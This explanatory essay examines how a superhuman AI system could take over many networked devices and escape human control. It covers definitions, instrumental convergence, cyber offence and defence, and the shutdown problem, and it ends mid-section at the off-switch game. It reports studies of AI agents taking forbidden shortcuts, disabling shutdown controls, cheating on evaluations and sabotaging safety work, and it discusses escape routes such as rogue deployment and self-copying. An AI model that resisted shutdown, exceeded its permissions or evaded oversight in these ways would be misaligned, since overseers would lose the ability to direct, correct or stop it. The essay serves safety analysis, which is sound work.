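# Loss of control to superhuman AI: how a system could take over many devices and stop answering to people

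## What it means to lose control of an AI system

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct it, change it or stop it. In one scenario, an AI system that reliably outperforms people gains control of many computers and other networked devices within a few years, and no longer follows human instructions, including instructions to stop. Nothing like this has happened. Governments, AI companies and researchers are planning for the possibility, though they disagree about how likely it is and what would count as losing control.

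### Models, weights and machines

Physically, a working AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a lot of hardware to run it. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of these weights until the outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A plain chatbot only returns text. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, it can run a command, read the result and pick the next command. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

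Frontier models, the most capable of their time, run in data centres on large numbers of specialised chips. The phone or laptop on which somebody uses one mostly passes messages to and from the model. An AI system could therefore take over a computer in two ways. It could run a copy of itself there, which requires the model's weights and powerful hardware, or it could send the machine commands while the model runs elsewhere. A home router, for example, is too small to hold a frontier model but can still take commands. Device takeover covers both cases and means that an AI system decides what a computer or networked machine does without the owner's authorisation. Either way, the system still depends on physical infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds that an AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power,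 production and robots.

### Three published definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, applies the term "loss of control" to AI systems that run "outside of anyone's control", where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The new wording includes cases where people know how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous, as it would be if the only remedy were to switch off a country's data centres.

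According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission names loss of control as one of four systemic risks and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The third wording comes from the research organisation RAND. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It also urges governments to agree on a shared definition, which did not exist at the time.

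A real case shows how much these definitions differ. In 2025 a coding agent wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Commission's wording covers this, because the users could not reliably direct the model. Bengio and colleagues' wording does not, because getting the agent back under control was easy. RAND's is harder to apply, because oversight failed but the result was nowhere near catastrophic. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss the case and argue that the Commission cannot have meant to include it, because the Code reserves the label "systemic" for risks with a significant impact on the EU market. That seems right as a reading of the whole document, though the Commission's sentence is very broad on its own.

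Only the Commission's definition breaks control into parts. It joins them with "or", so a model that follows everyday orders but that nobody can retrain or switch off would meet the definition. The definition doesn't mention harm or recovery, though elsewhere the Code lists speed and difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. RAND's definition requires bad consequences, so it would exclude a system that escaped all supervision but then did little.

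Only Bengio and colleagues include the difficulty of regaining control in their definition. Their word "anyone's" also excludes cases where control passes to someone else. If a criminal steals a model and directs it successfully, the developer has lost control, but the criminal has it, so under their definition no loss of control has occurred. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, instead ask whether the developer can still predict and steer the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes the operator's point of view.

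The Commission's three verbs are the best place to start for the device scenario, because people can check each of them as events unfold. They may learn how hard it is to regain control only by trying, perhaps months later, so a definition that depends on this is of little use to anyone who has to decide during an incident whether a loss of control is under way. Reversibility is better treated as a further question about a loss of control that has already begun.

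### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control can be active, where an AI system behaves in ways that work against oversight, or passive, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. In the passive case that Uuk and colleagues describe, organisations under competitive pressure would delegate important decisions to AI systems they have come to trust, and the decisions would become too complex or opaque for anyone to review. The best-known example of passive loss of control is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture.

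Writers differ on whether "loss of control" includes over-reliance on AI. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss over-reliance elsewhere, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both in a single definition. Two people who give a probability of "loss of control" may therefore be talking about different events.

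Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into adversarial and accidental cases, which call for different responses. An accidental failure stops once somebody breaks the connections that sustain it, so automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, are suitable. Against an adversary, which adapts to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher proposes measures that people escalate deliberately, from closer monitoring up to shutting down power. "Accidental" is broader than "passive" because it includes groups of AI agents that interact faster than human supervisors can follow, where no one chose to hand over control.

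The device scenario is an active loss of control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) draw a further distinction between sudden and accumulative cases. Gradual disempowerment is accumulative, and the device scenario is fast by comparison. A person may or may not have intended the outcome. Somebody could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI systems ought to be free of it. The more common worry is misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users without anyone having asked it to.

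Loss of control is distinct from misalignment. An AI system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend, and such a system would stay controllable. But Uuk and colleagues note that people might still control a misaligned system if the safety measures around it were strong enough. So people lose control only if the system is misaligned and those measures also fail.

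### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried to get past the disagreement over wording by looking at what people who write about loss of control describe. They had checked whether other industries could help, but in the car industry the phrase refers to something like a skid. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents, and kept the 12 that gave enough detail to estimate the financial cost of the outcome.

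They placed these 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. From the result they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
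- **Strict loss of control:** maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reach $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper line is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two lines: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The other four ended in extinction. Because none of the scenarios was a deviation, Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" should not cover the everyday failures of present AI systems.

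Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the plot, which puts every scenario on a single diagonal line. The three degrees are still useful labels, but the 12 points do not show that severity and persistence rise together, because the method assumed it. The share of extinction scenarios may also be too high, as they acknowledge, because extinction is unusually easy to put a dollar figure on. And they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to describe many small mishaps. The empty corner at the bottom of the plot is therefore weak evidence about how people ought to use the term.

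A takeover of many devices would be a bounded loss of control, at least at first. The most similar case in the review is a story called CyberChain Reaction, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and severely slows hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow but possible. A device takeover would look like a larger version of this as long as people could still disconnect the machines, even if doing so caused terrible harm. It would become a strict loss of control only if the harm were both permanent and on the scale of extinction.

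Instructions, modification, shutdown and the cutting of hardware or networks could all fail permanently while people lived on, worse off, among machines they no longer governed. This outcome would be maximally persistent but not maximally severe, so a plot that uses one number for both persistence and severity cannot represent it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and notes that the impossible ones need not end in extinction. This division is simpler and more useful for this scenario.

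### Robust superhuman capability

The scenario also assumes a system with robust superhuman capability, meaning that it performs better than the best human experts across nearly all relevant tasks, and does so reliably, not only on its best attempts. The top level of one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is a system that "outperforms 100% of humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a slightly lower bar, for systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

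The last condition matters because a system could be superhuman at breaking into machines but far too erratic to keep control of them. If it can make a thousand attempts unobserved, it needs only one to succeed, so only its best attempt matters. But it would then have to keep control of thousands of different machines while their owners look for anything odd and respond to what they find, and a single bad mistake may expose the whole operation.

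In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure a model's worst attempt, rather than its best or average attempt as ordinary tests do. Working at Google, they wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, sixteen correct answers in all. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the sixteen-out-of-sixteen measure, they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

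If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The observed rate was 86%, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. Clustered weaknesses are easier to find, both for a developer who wants to remove them and for a defender who wants to exploit them.

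The exam result does not mean that AI is less dependable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if a model in their trial panel had already got it wrong at least once, so models should fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Human raters working without tools scored 91% on the original question from each family, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked the same person sixteen times. The exam does show that a model with a high score on one try can have a much lower rate of getting everything right.

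The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are superhuman at some tasks but not robustly superhuman overall. They have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of university competitive programming, and AI-assisted work has produced formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Kelly and colleagues also cite a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. No published result shows the same superiority across nearly all relevant tasks, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows uneven reliability even on easy ones. That exam uses single questions without tools, so it does not measure how dependable agents are over long jobs. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but the length of task that agents could manage had been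 doubling about every seven months, so the figure was soon out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that progress may stay uneven, with systems far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. Such a system could still be dangerous if it were strong at the skills needed to take over devices. Controlling computers mostly involves text and code, so trouble counting coffee mugs in a picture would not hinder much of it.

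## The argument that a superhuman system could gain control of many devices

The argument for the device scenario draws on philosophy for the system's motives and on computer security for its means. Laid out in full, it has six premises:

1. The system pursues some aim beyond its instructions.
2. More computing power and access would serve that aim.
3. The system is better at finding weaknesses in software than the people and programs defending it.
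4. Enough devices are within its reach.
5. The system can operate from those devices.
6. It regains devices faster than people remove it from them.

All six premises must be true for the argument to work. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80% is just an illustration, but it shows why a good objection to a single premise greatly weakens the argument.

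### Where an unwanted aim would come from

Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward a model for a measurable proxy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes some well-known results. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers moved it to a place full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

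Thorstad accepts these cases but doubts that we can learn much from them about advanced systems, because the agents were very simple. A language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

But a model can understand what people want without acting on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this to training, which rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent that cheats has an aim its users never gave it, so a weak version of the first premise is already true.

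The takeover scenario requires a goal that lasts well beyond the task, and cheating on tests is poor evidence of one. A system that aims only to pass today's test has no use for ten thousand computers next month. A person could also supply the goal. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, considers this the simplest route, because once a recipe for a dangerous system is widely available, it takes only one or a few people who want to cause mass harm. Better alignment methods don't prevent this if those people choose not to use them.

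### What instrumental convergence shows

The standard explanation for why a system with an unintended goal would try to take control of other people's computers is instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the idea in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to resist, even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. Extra resources would help it play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

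Omohundro also expected the preferences of advanced systems to become more consistent over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its money. He thought a self-improving system would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like the rational agent of economics, which always picks the action with the highest expected value.

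The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and was more careful about this step, arguing that an agent has little reason to fix its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Bostrom paired the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, so a very intelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi.

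Bostrom lists five things that would help with most final goals:

- **Self-preservation**, because an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity**, meaning that nobody changes the goal.
- **Cognitive enhancement**, which leads to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection**, which gets more out of the same inputs.
- **Resource acquisition**, since matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

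Even a modest goal could lead a system to acquire resources without limit. A system told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check that there were 32, as long as checking had no downside for it. Bostrom also notes that software can easily copy itself, so the survival of any one copy may matter less to it than the survival of its goal. For a system spread over many devices, losing most of them would then be little more than a setback.

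But Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or that has rivals of similar power. Both conditions would hold for an AI system in the near future, surrounded by human institutions and other AI systems.

### Why useful means do not prove that a system will seek them

Thorstad's main objection is that the thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about things such as fairness and the welfare of others. An AI system could likewise have several goals that limit one another.

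Thorstad then adds a third and much stronger claim, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments for existential risk need this claim. The device scenario requires only that a system be willing to take other people's machines and keep them against their owners' wishes. Thorstad's criticism still applies, but the argument has less to prove.

Several researchers have tried to close it with mathematics. The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines at length. It treats the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and defines the power an agent has in state *s* as

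Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well the agent could expect to do after *s* if its reward function were not yet known.

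Roughly, the theorem is that states with more options give at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards. For example, a patient agent might have to choose one of four states to stay in forever, one of which is shutdown. If we shuffle four different rewards among the states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so most such agents would avoid it.

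Thorstad's best reply is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting method, most agents should enter Dreamland. If they would, making agents safe is easy. If they would recognize the trick and stay out, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. Either way, the theorem gives little reason to expect agents to resist shutdown. But the reply doesn't refute Omohundro's simpler point that a chess robot can't play while it is off.

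Another worry is that AI systems don't get their goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It proves that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that training gives the agent such a goal at all.

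Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a middle position. Tarsney asks whether an agent with a randomly chosen ranking of outcomes would pick the option that lets it bring about a wider range of them, and finds that it would on several definitions of power. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power. An agent that likes most outcomes would choose protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes would choose the means to reach the few good ones.

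Tarsney finds that the thesis predicts an agent's behaviour much better when the agent has a good chance of getting near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. The thesis may predict very little in a world with many strong actors. The motive in the second premise therefore depends partly on the technical premises after it. A system that expects defenders to catch it has much less to gain by trying to take control, so good defences would remove some of the motive as well as the opportunity, unless the system misjudged its chances.

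### What current models do

Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested whether existing models overreach in this way. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-like computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade. For example, an agent could take another team's cloud-computing credits without approval, or disable the controls that were about to shut down a training run.

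Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the experimenters blocked the honest way to finish the job, leaving only the shortcut. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

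In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux machine for 2,800 tasks and looked for signs of power-seeking, such as unneeded privileges or hidden activity. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated rates between zero and about 5%, depending on the model. The judges detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly told to do it, so the low rates are probably not due to the judges missing it.

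These results fit the modest version of instrumental convergence, since models sometimes use forbidden means when they need them to finish a task. The results show no sign of a model gathering resources for a purpose of its own, though short tasks would give it few opportunities to do so.

Omohundro's qualifier, "unless explicitly counteracted", matters because developers do try to train such behaviour away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this could backfire. If power-seeking tends to produce results that earn rewards, punishing the cases people notice may teach a model to hide it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith is sympathetic to the convergence argument but lists it among the "top candidates for ways that the abstractions employed might mislead". His assessment seems about right, because the second premise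 is plausible for a system that already has a lasting aim and a good chance of success, but much weaker for trained models in general.

### Whether defenders with AI can keep up

A system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything would presumably outperform them at finding flaws in software. Attackers also have an advantage, according to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, because one critical flaw may be enough to do damage, while defenders have to find and fix them all to be secure.

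One objection is that defenders will have AI too. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%, according to the same update. A program's maintainers can run such a search before releasing it.

The most direct evidence comes from 23 contests between AI agents, reported in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). Defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted only if it also kept the service running and stopped every intrusion, a result the paper calls an equilibrium. But with so few contests, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The contests also don't show what would happen if the attacker were far more capable than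 the defender.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unfixed flaws as a queue. New flaws arrive, and each leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. If AI makes flaws arrive four times as fast and speeds up both attack and defence by the same factor, the average number in the queue stays the same, and each flaw stays open for only a quarter as long on average. A general speed-up therefore need not favour attackers.

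*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of model, is less reassuring. In one version, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth stays below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the slow step, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited. The rates in both papers are illustrative, so the papers show which quantities matter but not their actual values.

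Figures from 2026 suggest that fixing software flaws is currently harder than finding them. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) write that AI has been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. A rushed patch can break the system it was meant to protect, and Hendrix and Faler cite a run of outages that month as a possible example.

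Defenders often find disclosed flaws first, so a large number of disclosures is partly good news. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain overall.

The benefits will also be uneven. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, whose defences lag behind. Until now, a shortage of skilled labour has limited the number of attacks, and AI loosens that limit for attackers whether or not a small hospital has modernised. *Certifying Ghosts* offers a partial answer with a model that organisations can run on their own hardware, though someone still has to install it. The model matched a frontier model's defensive results and, in one complex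 scenario, detected the attacker ten times faster.

So if defenders have comparable AI, the third premise probably fails for well-run organisations, but the AI helps everyone else much less. And if the system trying to take control is the most capable in existence, the only equally skilled defender may be another copy of it, which could share the aim that made the first one dangerous. Defenders who don't trust the copy would have to rely on weaker models and on the advantages of owning the machines.

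### Reaching machines and operating from them

The fourth premise, that enough devices are within reach, rests on the number of devices online and the access that people grant voluntarily. Bengio points out that an AI system can copy itself to any number of computers "to which it has access" and pool what the copies learn. His point depends largely on that access, which people can withhold. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions its task requires, an established rule in computer security.

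Stix and colleagues doubt that people will stick to it. As AI systems improve, companies and governments will have more economic and strategic reasons to use them in important places and give them wider powers. The researchers expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. Such a system might already have legitimate access to many devices, so it would not need to break into them.

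The fifth premise, that the system operates from those devices, involves a choice between the two kinds of device takeover, and each has a drawback. The system could run copies of itself, but most hardware capable of this is in data centres that somebody owns, pays for and monitors. Sending commands works on far more devices, but people who find the source of the commands can cut it off. This trade-off doesn't depend on the exact computing needs of large models, which the next sections cover.

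One way around this problem is for the system to stay on its developer's servers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how AI agents could sabotage safety work at the company that built them and set up an unauthorised deployment on its servers. Because suitable hardware, the model's weights and a fast network are already there, this deployment would be easier to run than one scattered over stolen machines. But the company could also shut it down, so it would last only while nobody noticed or nobody acted.

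### Holding on to devices

Taking over many devices for a day would be a serious incident but not a lasting loss of control. A lasting loss requires the sixth premise, that the system regains devices at least as fast as people remove it from them.

If the system gains 1,000 devices a day and people clean each one after ten days on average, the number under its control levels off at about 10,000. If people take five days, it levels off at about 5,000. When the devices it holds help it to gain more, the result depends on how many further devices each one leads to before people clean it. If the average is above one, the number under its control grows until the system runs out of devices it can reach. If the average is below one, the takeover dies out. Defenders can therefore stop a takeover without protecting every device, as long as they keep that average below one.

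This arithmetic also leaves out that human defenders don't have to clean machines one by one. A single update can close a flaw on millions of them, and a network operator can disconnect whole regions at once, so an attacker that depends on one flaw could lose most of its devices overnight.

The counterargument is that a superhuman system would have other flaws left to exploit and would adapt to each response. Drastic measures also hurt the people who use them, since hospitals and banks are on the same networks, and officials may hesitate for days when the system needs only hours to take advantage of the delay. AI can help defenders with detection and repair, but it can't make that decision easy. The sixth premise therefore depends as much on institutions as on software. It looks weak if defenders can detect the system quickly and are willing to accept an outage, and much stronger if they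 are slow or divided.

### How published scenarios order the stages

The premises are in logical order, which isn't necessarily the order of events. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes four phases. At first the system depends on its human developers. It then becomes better than they are at improving AI and quickly raises its own intelligence. Next, it hides its intentions while it prepares. It acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. In this sequence, the gain in intelligence comes first, and control of outside machines is one of the results.

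*AI will not want to self improve* (2026), by the law scholar Peter Salib, argues that a system might see an improved successor as a danger for the same reason people do, which is that it might not share the original's goals. Much depends on the order in which three abilities arrive: improving itself, recognising this risk, and aligning the improved version. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. Even if he is right, his argument is weaker against device takeover than against Bostrom's sequence. An exact copy starts with the same goals as the original, so a system could be wary of improving itself and still be willing to copy itself onto other devices.

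*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* instead starts with agents that already work inside an AI company, where they could gain an unauthorised foothold before any outside device is involved. The paper treats a rapid rise in capability from automating AI research as a separate danger. In early 2026, METR examined such footholds in practice in a pilot assessment of rogue deployment risk, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

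In Stix and colleagues' account, AI systems first gain the access that leaves society in a state of vulnerability, and a catalyst arrives later, perhaps after several years. The catalyst may be misalignment or a malfunction in a system that has no unwanted aim. If it is a malfunction, the argument does not need its first premise, although it is hard to see how a malfunction could keep regaining devices against people trying to stop it.

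The order of events affects which warning signs would appear first. In Bostrom's sequence, the clearest sign would be a sudden jump in capability, followed by a period in which the system behaves well on purpose. In the company scenario, it would be unexplained activity on the developer's own servers. If Stix and colleagues are right, the first sign is the permissions people have given to AI systems, which they can see without catching any system misbehaving.

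### Why the scenario takes a few years

Software can spread between connected machines in hours, so the "few years" in the scenario is mostly a guess about how long it will take to develop a capable enough system. That guess is based on recent growth in the length of programming tasks that agents can complete, which Bengio and colleagues reported was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about 35-fold in three years. Nobody knows whether this growth will continue, or whether agents that can complete longer programming tasks would also be reliable enough overall to keep control of thousands of devices.

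Physical industry moves much more slowly. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and a system that controls computers can't speed this up much without workers or robots. A takeover within a few years would therefore involve devices that already exist, and people would still have to supply the electricity and replace failed chips.

This dependence gives people leverage, but it also gives the system a reason to wait. Bostrom observed that an agent with an unwanted goal might cooperate while that served the goal, then abruptly turn against people once it didn't. On that reasoning, a system that needs human technicians would avoid open conflict until it could replace them with robots or make them comply. People could learn little about its aims from its good behaviour in the meantime.

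Cutting the power to a data centre is easy when it runs only the AI system, but much harder when the same building also handles a country's payments or its hospital records. A system with years to prepare could arrange for its own computing to run alongside services that people can't do without.

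## Why a system might stop answering to people, and what would have to fail

Cutting the power is the bluntest way to direct an AI system, and people would normally try other ways first. Human direction consists of four means:

- **Instructions:** the system does what people ask, including when they ask it to stop.
- **Change:** its operator can retrain the model or rewrite the software around it.
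- **Stopping:** its operator can end the program that runs the model, or cancel the passwords and digital keys it uses.
- **Cutting off:** somebody, not necessarily the operator, can switch off the hardware or disconnect the network.

Severed control means that all four methods of control have failed. Instructions work only if the system cooperates. The other three methods act on the software and machines that run the system, so they can work even if it refuses every order.

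In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) explains why a model achieves little just by refusing to shut down. When a user asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends it. Likewise, a model's objection to its own shutdown has no effect until some program carries out the model's output, and people can stop that program by ordinary means. This holds as long as people control the program, but a system that had copied itself to other hardware might control the program as well.

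Obedience also does little good if the system obeys the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

### Losing one means without losing the rest

A model that ignores instructions while it runs on its developer's servers has escaped only one of the four means of control. The developer can still retrain it, end the program or unplug the machines. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This shows how much power a developer has over a model that only the developer hosts, although it did not test control over a model that resists.

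When a thief steals a model and directs it, this isn't severed control, because the thief has all four means of control over the stolen copy, even though the developer has none.

The hardest case is a system that runs where no responsible person knows about it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described this case to the Associated Press in September 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). He imagines a system that bends the rules to reach its goals and arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer could no longer turn it off. Nobody else would try, because the system would be paying its own bills or the people paying would not know it was there.

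That is true of the developer, but the cloud company could unplug the system as soon as it found out. All four means might still work in Aguirre's case, and they fail only because nobody knows to use them. If someone discovered the system, they could work again within minutes, unless the system had made more copies by then.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the same reporter that an internet takeover is unlikely anytime soon because very few places could host today's most capable models. That scarcity makes Aguirre's scenario less likely and gives investigators fewer places to search. Thickstun agreed that the situation could become hard to control if models could copy themselves widely, since a copy might end up in a country such as Russia, where outsiders could not reach it.

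These cases show that a single cause can defeat all four means of control at once. People can't instruct, retrain, stop or unplug a system they don't know about. If a system moves to hardware whose owner refuses to help, everyone except that owner loses nearly as much control. Treating the four means as independent safeguards would therefore understate the risk. If each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 cases.

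### The shutdown problem

Instrumental convergence suggests that a system might resist being shut down because it can't pursue most goals while it is off. The shutdown problem is how to design a system that has no incentive to resist but is still useful.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) states the problem formally. The agent in the paper has a shutdown button and always picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the agent's goals. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Until somebody presses the button, it should do its job.

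Rewarding an agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button is difficult because the reward has to be the right size. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from carrying on. If shutting down earns 50, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 150, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the right figure changes whenever the agent expects more or fewer points from carrying on.

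Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. This removes the agent's incentive to influence the button. But because the adjustment compensates the agent for any utility it would lose by shutting down, the agent also places no value on being able to shut down properly. If it wrote the software for a fleet of automated building machines, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the button. Similarly, a system that spreads to new devices would have no reason to give its copies a working off switch.

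The method also distorts the agent's view of its chances by making it plan as if the shutdown button will never be pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it concludes that the coin will land heads, values this plan at 10 points, and builds the arm. The same reasoning could lead a more powerful system to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail.

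Soares and colleagues also did not think that penalties for deception would help, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalties didn't cover. They left the problem open.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the agent unsure about what people want, so that a person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

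In their game, a robot is considering an action that has value *U* to a person. The robot is trying to get the best result for the person but doesn't know *U*. It has three options:

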